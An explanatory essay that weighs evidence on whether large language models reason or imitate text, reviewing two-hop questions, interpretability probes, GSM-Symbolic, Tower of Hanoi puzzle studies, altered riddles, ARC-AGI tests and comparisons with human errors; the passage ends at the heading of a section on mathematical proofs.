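# Do language models reason step by step or generate plausible text? The evidence, including grokking

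## What does it mean to ask whether a language model reasons?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, which can pass professional exams, write working software and solve competition problems in mathematics. People usually have to reason to do these things. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion by linking intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. Researchers disagree about whether language models reason in this sense or imitate the writing of people who did, and many hold a view somewhere in between.

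The disagreement over whether language models reason is partly about what the models do and partly about what "reasoning" means. Separating the two requires some knowledge of how the models work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates a token's list with information from the tokens around it, drawing most on the ones that matter in context. For example, the list for "it" can come to carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. A second component then transforms each list on its own. The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the layers, determine what these operations do. After the last layer, the network gives a probability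 to every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call this design a transformer.

The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write the quantity that the network computes as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a trained model puts most of the probability on "be". Training starts from random weights. An algorithm feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the weights so that this token would have scored higher. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token: about 0.7 if that probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. This task is next-token prediction, and developers run it over trillions of words.

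The program still has to pick a token. The simplest method, called greedy decoding, is to always take the most probable one (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025, *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*). More often, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. It then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The random draw is weak evidence that the model is guessing, because it happens after the network has computed the probabilities, and a user can switch it off.

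After this training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. In 2022 researchers found that models solved more multi-step problems if the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. The intermediate text that a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write a chain of thought without being asked, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a piece of code that must run, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, says that models went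 from guessing answers, to thinking when prompted, to learning how to think. Those labels assume an answer to whether models reason, but the training has changed either way, because the reward now depends on getting the problem right rather than on matching what a person wrote.

### Four ways to reach 1964

The question "In what year was Barack's wife born?", where Barack is Barack Obama, requires two facts: his wife is Michelle Obama, and she was born in 1964. Researchers therefore call it a two-hop question. Michelle Obama, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. A language model could arrive at 1964 in at least four ways.

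The least interesting explanation is recall, in which the model reproduces a sentence from its training text, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". This is memorisation, the fitting of training examples one by one in a way that does not help with new ones. Recall is the likely explanation if a search of the training data finds the sentence, and the model fails on other couples for whom the marriage and the wife's birth year are just as well documented but never appear together.

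The model could also answer by association. The words "Barack", "wife" and "born" each make certain years more probable, and the model outputs the most probable year without relying on any particular sentence or identifying the wife. We can test for this by changing the relation in the question, since Barack's mother was born in 1942 and Barack himself in 1961. A model that works by association will tend to give the same few years whichever relative the question mentions, and its errors will be years that often occur near Barack's name.

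The model might instead join the two facts internally. Some layers identify the person in question as Michelle Obama, later layers look up her year of birth, and the model outputs only the year. This is implicit reasoning, and both facts come from parametric memory, the information stored in the weights. Researchers can hardly establish this from questions and answers alone, so they look inside the network. Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for saying that an internal state represents something, and both apply here. The state must carry the information, and the network must use it. A researcher can check the first condition with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the network's internal numbers. Finding "Michelle Obama" in the middle layers with a probe meets only that condition, since the network might not use the name. To test for use, the researcher replaces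 the internal pattern for Michelle Obama with the one for Laura Bush. If the answer changes to 1946, the year Laura Bush was born, the network was using the bridge entity to find the year.

The model may instead write the middle step down: "Barack's wife is Michelle Obama. Michelle Obama was born in 1964." Once the name is in the text, the model only has to answer a question about one fact. We can test whether the answer depends on the written step by preventing the model from writing it or by editing it. If someone changes the written name to Laura Bush and the model still answers 1964, the answer did not come from that sentence.

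A model may use more than one of these methods. It may recall the answer for famous couples and fail on obscure ones, or write out a middle step after it has already computed the answer internally. The Obamas are a poor subject for a real experiment because so much has been written about them that every method would produce 1964. Careful experimenters use invented people, or facts whose presence in the training data they control.

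That control lets researchers measure generalisation, or correct performance on examples that were not in the training data. Suppose a model has seen single facts about thousands of invented people and has practised two-hop questions about some of them. An in-distribution test asks new two-hop questions built from facts that already appeared in the practice questions. An out-of-distribution test differs from training in a stated way, for instance by asking about people whose facts the model has only seen singly. The second test is much harder to pass by memorising pairs. Millière and Buckner report a clear example from grammar, in which models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side still made the two agree when many words separated them.

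The phrase "in a stated way" matters because whether a case counts as close to the training data depends on how similarity is measured. Sceptics often say that models merely interpolate, handling cases close to their training data and failing on distant ones. With a loose enough measure, every case a model gets right would count as close.

### "It only predicts plausible text"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a familiar argument that a language model does not reason because it learned to predict the next token and therefore does nothing else. The argument fails, they say, because later training optimises models for things other than predicting text, and because the objective that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does.

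The birth-year question shows the second mistake. When the training text reads "Barack's wife was born in" and the next token is the year, the penalty depends only on how much probability the network gave to that year. Recall, association and joining the two facts internally all reduce the penalty, and training favors one over another only if it is easier to reach from the current weights. "Plausible text" describes the training target without specifying how the network reaches it.

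A network's training task alone does not show how it makes its predictions, as a well-known experiment with the board game Othello illustrates. Researchers trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only on transcripts of Othello moves, yet probes could read the state of the board from its internal activations. When the researchers flipped the internal record of one square, the network's predicted next moves changed to fit the altered board. Next-token prediction had therefore produced a usable record of a board that the network had never received as input. Later work, which Millière and Buckner also describe, suggests that the network keeps this record through a large collection of local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than through one consistent procedure.

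A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it must output a token. Mathematical results show that a chain of thought widens the class of problems transformers can solve, because each written token gives the network another pass. These limits on what a model could compute don't rule out answering a two-hop question without writing the intermediate step, because two hops require so few steps.

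### From right answers to reasoning

The opposite mistake, just as common, is to conclude that a model must be reasoning because it gets hard questions right. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of possible exchanges. Its answers would be as good as anyone's, but it would not work through any steps to reach them. Language models differ from Blockhead in that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. But a model can still be right for reasons that have little to do with the problem, either because the test questions leaked into its training data or because a superficial cue happens to correlate with the correct answer.

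In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) compares testing a language model to a job interview. Asking why manhole covers are round may once have revealed how a candidate thinks, but now it mostly reveals who has studied the question banks. Kambhampati's group tried to address this problem with Blocks World, a standard set of block-stacking puzzles. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of them. When the group disguised the names of the objects and actions but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4's score collapsed, while ordinary planning software was unaffected. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is little evidence about current models, but the test's design remains more useful. In a much-discussed 2025 study, Apple researchers investigated the same suspicion, that models recall solutions rather than reason, by making puzzles harder.

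Failures need the same caution, because a system may have an ability and use it unreliably. People are more willing to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, and they find a certain logic puzzle easier when it is about underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models show much the same pattern. We don't conclude from these errors that people cannot reason.

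Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that some models beat people on reasoning tests. They reply that such a model may have seen many similar problems in training, like a student who has seen enough worked solutions to match a new problem to an old template. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't fully explain any particular success until someone finds the similar problems or shows that the model fails when the template no longer fits. Without that evidence, the same reply could be made whatever the model did.

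### What the disputants mean by "reasoning"

The most famous sceptical phrase in this debate, "stochastic parrots", predates ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings but the training data contain only forms, so a model trained on them has no access to meaning, and readers supply any sense they find in its output. The linguist Emily Bender has not softened this view. In the El País interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), she repeats that language models only manipulate form, and Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, list "reasoning" and "chain of thought" among the terms that wrongly suggest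 a human-like mind.

Even if the argument about meaning is correct, it does not explain how a model gets to 1964. A program that checks formal proofs also manipulates symbols without knowing what they refer to, but it still goes through the steps. The parrot argument is about understanding, so it bears on reasoning only if reasoning requires understanding, as many people think it does. The stronger claim in the 2021 paper is that the output rests on no model of the world at all. This is partly an empirical matter, and Othello-GPT counts against the claim, at least if it is meant to cover every model trained on sequences.

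Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, comes at the question through definitions. Those in use mostly amount to thinking about something in a logical and systematic way to reach a conclusion, and Højer argues that nothing in a transformer answers to this. A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite window of text, so one can describe it as a Markov kernel: a rule, here written κ, that assigns to each context x a probability distribution over next tokens, and for which nothing outside x matters. Logical-looking behaviour is then a regularity in κ. Højer defines two such regularities. Let t be any rewording that preserves the logic of a context. The model is approximately invariant under rewording if

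TV( κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. "In what year was Barack's wife born?" and "What is the birth year of the woman Barack married?" ought to yield nearly the same distribution. The other regularity concerns rules of logic. If y follows from x by a rule, the model should satisfy κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, and go on doing so when the wording changes. The smaller ε and δ are, the more the model behaves like a reasoner. Højer would still call this "inference", in the statistician's sense of passing from a sample to a generalisation.

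The two measures are useful, though Højer proposes them without reporting any measurements. Describing a language model as a Markov kernel does not show that it lacks logic, as Højer wants it to, because a program that ran a theorem prover on the text in its window and printed the result would also be a Markov kernel. Still, neither the architecture nor the training objective guarantees consistency, though people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either. Højer takes the idea of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose best-known experiments showed how easily people violate it.

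Kambhampati's standard is what he calls principled reasoning. A system that finds a shortcut to the answer meets it only if the system can also establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct. In his view, language models do approximate retrieval. Unlike a database, which returns stored entries exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word from loosely matching material, so it can be inventive but can also recall things inaccurately. He therefore recommends using models to propose answers and separate software to verify them. By 2026, reasoning models were in wide use, and he told Quanta Magazine that they fall between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He suggested that the chain of thought works like mumbling to oneself to jog the memory. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues,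 2025) urges researchers to stop calling that text a reasoning trace.

If language models work by approximate retrieval, their performance should drop when a problem's surface features become less familiar but its logic stays the same, so the idea can be tested. But "approximate" is vague. If the term also covers a model that combines two facts that never appeared together in its training data, using a procedure that works for any pair, it rules out very little.

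Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, holds the opposite view. In May 2026 one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", inviting doubters to read its chain of thought. OpenAI had released only a summary of that chain, rewritten by two human experts with the help of another model. Readers can follow the argument but cannot see how the model originally reached it. Bubeck doesn't define reasoning, and finds it more productive to discuss what the models can do. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, takes a similar attitude and gives a criterion: researchers often judge reasoning by behaviour, such as whether a model sustains a coherent chain of inference or revises a conclusion when new evidence arrives. That standard is sensible for choosing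 a model for a job, but it cannot settle this dispute because Blockhead would meet it.

Millière and Buckner arrange several definitions of reasoning from demanding to modest, without choosing one. The philosopher Paul Boghossian's is at the demanding end: a thinker reasons only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion. This requires beliefs, so if language models have none, they do not reason, whatever experiments on birth years show. Less demanding definitions describe reasoning in terms of computation. Nicholas Shea distinguishes transitions that depend on particular contents, such as following "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", from procedures that run the same way whatever they are about. Finding a person's spouse and then looking up the spouse's birth year is a procedure of the second kind, provided it works for any couple. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum also require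 sentence-like internal representations and a rule of logic. Buckner's own minimum requires neither, only a general procedure that responds to the structure of the problem.

The survey concludes that the case for reasoning in language models is tenuous under the demanding definitions, but that evidence increasingly suggests transformers can reason under the computational ones in principle, "if not in practice". In one experiment it cites, researchers trained a transformer to trace the values of variables through short programs. The network first relied on shallow shortcuts but ended with a general mechanism that worked for any of the variables and values. In large models trained on ordinary text, researchers have found a circuit, a group of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, that handles syllogisms on any subject. However, factual knowledge stored elsewhere in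 the same network can override this circuit when the training text contradicts the valid conclusion.

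## What do failures on altered and harder problems show?

Researchers alter problems to test whether a language model is reasoning or is like a pupil who has memorised the answers to long division problems and is lost once the teacher changes a digit. Some change details that should not affect the reasoning, such as the names in a sum about apples. Others keep the rules of a puzzle but make it longer. When accuracy falls, they often conclude that the model was not reasoning in the first place.

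The argument has four steps:

1. A system that solves problems by a general procedure stays accurate when someone changes only details that the procedure ignores.
2. The experiment changes only such details.
3. The model's accuracy falls.
4. So the model does not solve these problems by a general procedure, but by matching them to problems in its training data.

Critics mostly accept that accuracy fell, but they question whether the altered problems were no harder than the originals and whether a system with a general procedure would have stayed accurate. A person adding a column of figures uses a general method and still makes mistakes, more of them as the column gets longer. Even if the lower accuracy showed that a model lacked a general procedure, it would not show that the model was matching problems to its training data, because the model could be doing something else.

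### Changing the details of school mathematics

The best-known test that changes the details of problems is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that need only the four basic operations, and turned each into a template with variables for the names and numbers. They then generated 50 versions of each question and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Most models scored higher on the original questions than on the new versions, as they would if the originals had leaked into their training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

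Scores also varied between versions, but this is weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than Mirzadeh and colleagues take it to be. Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. If it had a 79% chance of getting each question right, which was its average score, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points between sets, and the measured standard deviation was 3.

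The researchers then made the questions harder by adding one or two conditions. For example, a question about the price of a phone call gained another price band and then a discount. Separately, they added irrelevant remarks. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

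The percentages of correct answers for four of the models show how differently these changes worked:

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the stronger models' scores. Critics have argued that even the overall drop is not statistically significant if one also treats the original 100 questions as a sample, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that this follows from the critics' assumptions. Adding conditions to the questions halved the small models' scores but did not change the score of o1-preview, one of the earliest reasoning models.

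Adding an irrelevant remark to the question produced the stronger result. It lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, and for several models the drop persisted even when the prompt contained eight worked versions of the same question without the remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models convert phrases into operations, such as "discount" into multiplication, without understanding what the phrases mean.

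Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a child might reasonably wonder whether the small kiwis count. The researchers did not give the questions to people, so nobody knows how many would have subtracted five. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In one question, Liam is buying school supplies at listed current prices that were 10% lower last year, and the task is to work out what he should pay now. o1-preview calculated last year's prices and used them for its answer.

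### Making puzzles longer

A year later, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, tested models on four puzzles whose length could be controlled. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two were Blocks World and a game of swapping red and blue checkers. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

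The team compared reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, to ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of both fell to roughly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

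Several details suggest that the length of the solutions was not the only cause of the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, though most could have written much more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, where it failed a puzzle with an 11-move solution. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer large River Crossing puzzles because these are rarer on the web. A long-standing critic of language models concluded from the results, in *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), that even reasoning models cannot reliably reason beyond their training distribution.

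Critics replied within days. One, quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not*, pointed out that a model cannot solve Hanoi with more than 13 disks because it cannot output that many moves. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) similarly calculated that at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. But the comment acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen suggests that they were cutting their answers short, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

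This explains some of the zeros but not the important ones. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, and report that with eight disks the first illegal or mistaken move came at around move 40 of 255. A model that only stopped early would have left a correct but incomplete list of moves, whereas these lists contained errors.

Lawsen's other, more damaging criticism was that Apple had marked the models as failing River Crossing puzzles that can't be solved. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple left those cases out of the revised paper and said that the main finding stands because most models already failed with three pairs.

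*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran both disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable cases of River Crossing, the model handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It also coped with the two-person boat, which Apple had used for three pairs. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. So the early River Crossing failure was specific to certain reasoning models.

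Limits on output length do not fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues avoided those limits by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks.

Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, though there were very few trials. The models could therefore produce the algorithm, but they may have recalled it, since the Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise. Producing an algorithm is also a different skill from carrying it out.

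### Slips that add up

The simplest explanation for the Hanoi collapse is that models make occasional mistakes. If a model gets each move right with probability p and never repairs an error, it gets all T moves right with probability pᵀ. At p = 0.99, its chance of solving the puzzle is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and about 0.003% with ten. This drop looks like a sudden loss of ability, even though the model's accuracy on each move is the same at every size.

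*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation with a variant of the puzzle. The model has to give the first c moves for ten disks, which are labelled in a random order so that a memorised solution won't work. Accuracy collapses as c grows, much as Apple found, and the curve fits a formula for small random errors that accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out one version of this idea by switching off the random draw of tokens in DeepSeek-R1, but its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. The collapse therefore didn't depend on the random draw, but errors in the network's own calculations, which happen before any token is drawn, could still have caused it.

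Random slips don't explain some of Apple's observations, such as the shrinking chains of thought. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames these results on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In a 2026 comment to Quanta Magazine about "modern models starting with GPT-5," he added that it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. He may well be right about the puzzles, but the article mentions no rerun that would confirm it. In the same article, Kambhampati says he thinks Apple exposed a limit on how many steps a model's training prepares it to follow. He thinks newer models can follow more steps but mostly haven't learned the underlying algorithms.

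Two 2026 papers from other groups continue this line of testing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* extends it to nine kinds of puzzle and again reports a sharp collapse in Hanoi. *LEAD* gives models the winning strategy for Hanoi and the checkers game and makes them write down the position after every move. This separates choosing a wrong move from losing track of the position. Neither paper settles how the newest models behave.

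The most informative recent experiment, in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026), uses random logical rules that turn a string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. Each rule has many terms, and each term checks whether three particular bits, out of 12, are all ones. The output depends on whether an odd or even number of the active terms hold. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new examples, and has to find the next term. It must work out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that contribution, and identify the three bits that explain what remains. There are 220 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time.

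With 15 known terms, the frontier model Sol 5.6 found the next term in ten out of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 in six out of ten. With 127 known terms, each model succeeded in three out of 100 attempts. With 255, Sol succeeded once and Opus never did. Both models ran at high reasoning effort, and none of these requests was cut off. When the researchers let the models write and run code, accuracy on completed attempts rose to between 95% and 100% with both 127 and 255 terms.

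Koplow and colleagues present this as evidence that reasoning collapses with depth, and at 255 terms it does. But the successes at 15 terms deserve as much attention. The rules are random, so the models cannot have seen them before, and guessing would produce ten correct answers in a row only about once in 10²³ tries. Sol 5.6 was therefore carrying out a procedure that works for new rules. The 255-term version required it to evaluate around 4,000 active terms across the 32 examples, all in writing, which few people could do without a mistake either.

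A follow-up with two smaller Qwen models supports this reading. The researchers let each model solve one step with code, then left the working program in view but stopped the model from running it. On the next step, both models scored at or below chance, even with three attempts to revise. They could not work through the correct procedure without running the code, just as the models Apple tested could not use the Hanoi algorithm.

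This is a serious limitation in practice. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google, whose laboratory has published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people need AI systems to carry out algorithms reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. But the Hanoi results alone don't establish whether the models lack a procedure or have one and execute it unreliably.

### Small models with known training data

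Outsiders rarely know what commercial models were trained on, so they cannot be sure that a problem is new to the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a group at Arizona State University led by Chengshuai Zhao avoided this difficulty by training small transformers from scratch. The problems used two operations on short strings of letters, shifting every letter along the alphabet and rotating the order of the letters. The models learned to write the intermediate string before the final one.

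The models were almost perfect on combinations of operations they had seen in training. On combinations missing from training, their accuracy fell to about zero, and they also failed on strings longer or shorter than the training strings. They kept writing fluent steps even when they failed. A little extra training on the new kind of problem fixed the failure, which the researchers interpret as widening the range of familiar problems rather than as learning to reason.

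The experiment shows that a transformer trained on next-token prediction can produce a tidy chain of thought by imitation and still fail on problems unlike its training data, but it is weak evidence about whether much larger models do the same. Training a network on only one or two operations doesn't favor a general rule for combining operations, since a narrower rule fits the data equally well. A model trained on most of the world's published code and mathematics sees thousands of operations in countless combinations, and general rules may fit that data more efficiently than many narrow ones. The success of Sol 5.6 on random rules suggests that it has learned something like general rules for at least some tasks.

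### Questions that resemble famous ones

The best way to test whether a model relies on recall is to write a question that looks familiar but has a different answer. If the model relies on recall, it should give the answer to the familiar question, and that specific mistake is more informative than a general drop in accuracy.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, made a similar change to multiple-choice exams. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", so that a model could no longer pick out a phrase it associated with the question and had to reject every alternative. Accuracy dropped by between 10% and 93% across 16 models. Models trained for reasoning lost much less, and model size predicted the drop poorly. The drop was also larger on public exam questions than on a private set, which suggests that some of the public questions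 had leaked into the training data.

The substitution may make the questions harder, because recognising a right answer is easier than ruling out three wrong ones, for people as well as for machines. Several large models scored lower than they would have by guessing. Ignorance alone would only bring a model down to the level of guessing, so these models were biased against the new option, perhaps because "none of the above" is seldom correct in the exams they were trained on. That would still be a reliance on familiar patterns, but in the format of the exam rather than its content.

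Psychologists at Princeton built a cleaner test out of riddles. In a well-known one, a cowboy arrives in a town on Friday and spends three days there, yet leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the last word to "Monday", so there is nothing to explain. The researchers wrote 30 such pairs and gave them to 100 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

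The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the real ones. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, nine times out of ten they had invented a trick where none was needed.

The researchers also tested for memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models could do this for up to 43% of the riddles. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they had memorised, but less likely to solve its altered version. Interference from the remembered answer would explain this pattern, whereas poor reasoning in general would have lowered both scores.

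This is the section's best evidence that models sometimes retrieve an answer when they should work one out, but it has limits. Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its thinking mode and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the result concerns quick replies. Some of the altered riddles also still ask how the situation is possible, which invites the reader to look for something odd. And the models did partly adjust to the change, giving inventive answers to half of the altered riddles, compared with 83% of the real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a literal answer in most cases.

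Thinking longer seems to help models with some kinds of trick question and not with others. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts trick questions by the kind of trap and includes some models with thinking switched on. On questions that tempt the reader into a default assumption, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking got 87% right and the older GPT-4o Mini got 7% right. But on questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with thinking had the lowest score of any model, 47%, and GPT-4o Mini had the highest, 73%.

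### Right answers to visual puzzles

Shortcuts can also produce correct answers. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute studied reasoning models on visual puzzles in which a solver sees a few examples of a pattern being changed and has to apply the same change to a new pattern. According to Quanta Magazine, the models did extremely well on puzzles designed to require abstraction, but did so using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". For example, a model might rely on the numbers that encode the colours when the intended rule concerns shapes. A high score then overstates how well the model would do on a new puzzle where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

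The puzzles belong to a tradition that began with ARC, a series of tests designed to measure how well a system copes with novelty. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the tests, describes how two models from 2026 failed. GPT-5.5 correctly identified that one game involved mirror images, but it went on to compare the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi instead of acting on that idea. Opus 4.7 tended to settle early on a false theory and pursue it energetically. In GPT-5.5's case, at least, recalling familiar games interfered with using a correct observation.

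Scores have since risen quickly. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. It also scored 95.8% on the earlier ARC-AGI-2, where OpenAI's o3 had scored 3% in May 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the verified results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

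These tests are no longer proof that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. Mitchell's finding still applies, because we can't tell from a percentage score which rule a model used. But shortcuts are harder to exploit in ARC-AGI-3's games than in still pictures, because a player with the wrong theory of a game usually gets stuck, as Opus 4.7 did.

### People make such mistakes too

If being misled by irrelevant details shows that a model is not reasoning, then perhaps people aren't reasoning either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) pursues this objection by testing 142 people and 46 language models on very simple scenarios. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, since the soup is not on the stove. People averaged 71% over the whole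 set.

People's mistakes depended heavily on details that should not matter. When the scenario mentioned coffee, 79% of people said it would get colder, compared with fewer than 1% when it mentioned stew. They also reasoned better about who is north of Milwaukee than about who is north of a painting. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so the errors were not lapses of attention.

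The models did poorly on many of the same types of question as people. For Google's gemma-4-12b, the correlation with human accuracy across types of question was 0.89. Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the model's attention heads, the separate units of its attention mechanism. Some heads responded when the researchers changed a relation that mattered, such as north to south, and others when they changed an incidental detail, such as a painting to a mountain. Disabling the heads that responded to incidental details made the model's answers much less like people's, while disabling those that responded to relations had less effect than disabling heads at random. The researchers conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies largely on pattern matching.

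The answer key for these scenarios is debatable. Someone who reads that a stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, which would be a sensible guess in ordinary conversation. The evidence from inside the network concerns what makes a model resemble people, not what makes it correct. Still, the behavioural result is enough to show that sensitivity to irrelevant content does not prove that a system cannot reason.

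Models and people may still reason differently. The best models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), beat the human participants and resembled them less than gemma-4-12b did, because they avoided mistakes that people commonly make. In the riddle experiment, models and people failed in opposite directions. People who misjudge the soup can also usually see the mistake once it is pointed out, an ability the simple tests do not measure. Because people make errors too, errors are not proof that a model isn't reasoning, but the comparison with people is a poor description of what the models are doing.

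### From a failure to its cause

People who rely on a model can act on a failure without knowing its cause. A model that subtracts small kiwis in a test may well subtract irrelevant figures in a set of accounts, and running code helped models with long calculations, whatever the reason they needed it. But such findings go out of date, because each applies to one model in one configuration, with or without thinking and tools. Most of the systems in the Apple studies are now several generations old.

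A lower score is much weaker evidence about mechanism, because a model might lose the same 30 points by recalling answers, by carrying out a sound procedure carelessly, or by taking the question in an unintended sense. These models should differ in the kind of mistake they make. A model that recalls answers should give the answer to the original problem, as happened with the riddles. A careless model should make more mistakes as the number of steps grows and fewer when a program does the work, as happened with the random rules. If the wording causes the mistakes, people should have trouble with the same questions, and a clearer version should help both people and models.

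By that standard, the evidence does not support one verdict for all problems. Claude Opus 4.6, answering quickly, had one of the largest drops on the altered riddles. Its successor Opus 4.8, given time to think, solved six out of ten random rules for which it had no answer to recall.

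## Can imitation explain new mathematical proofs?

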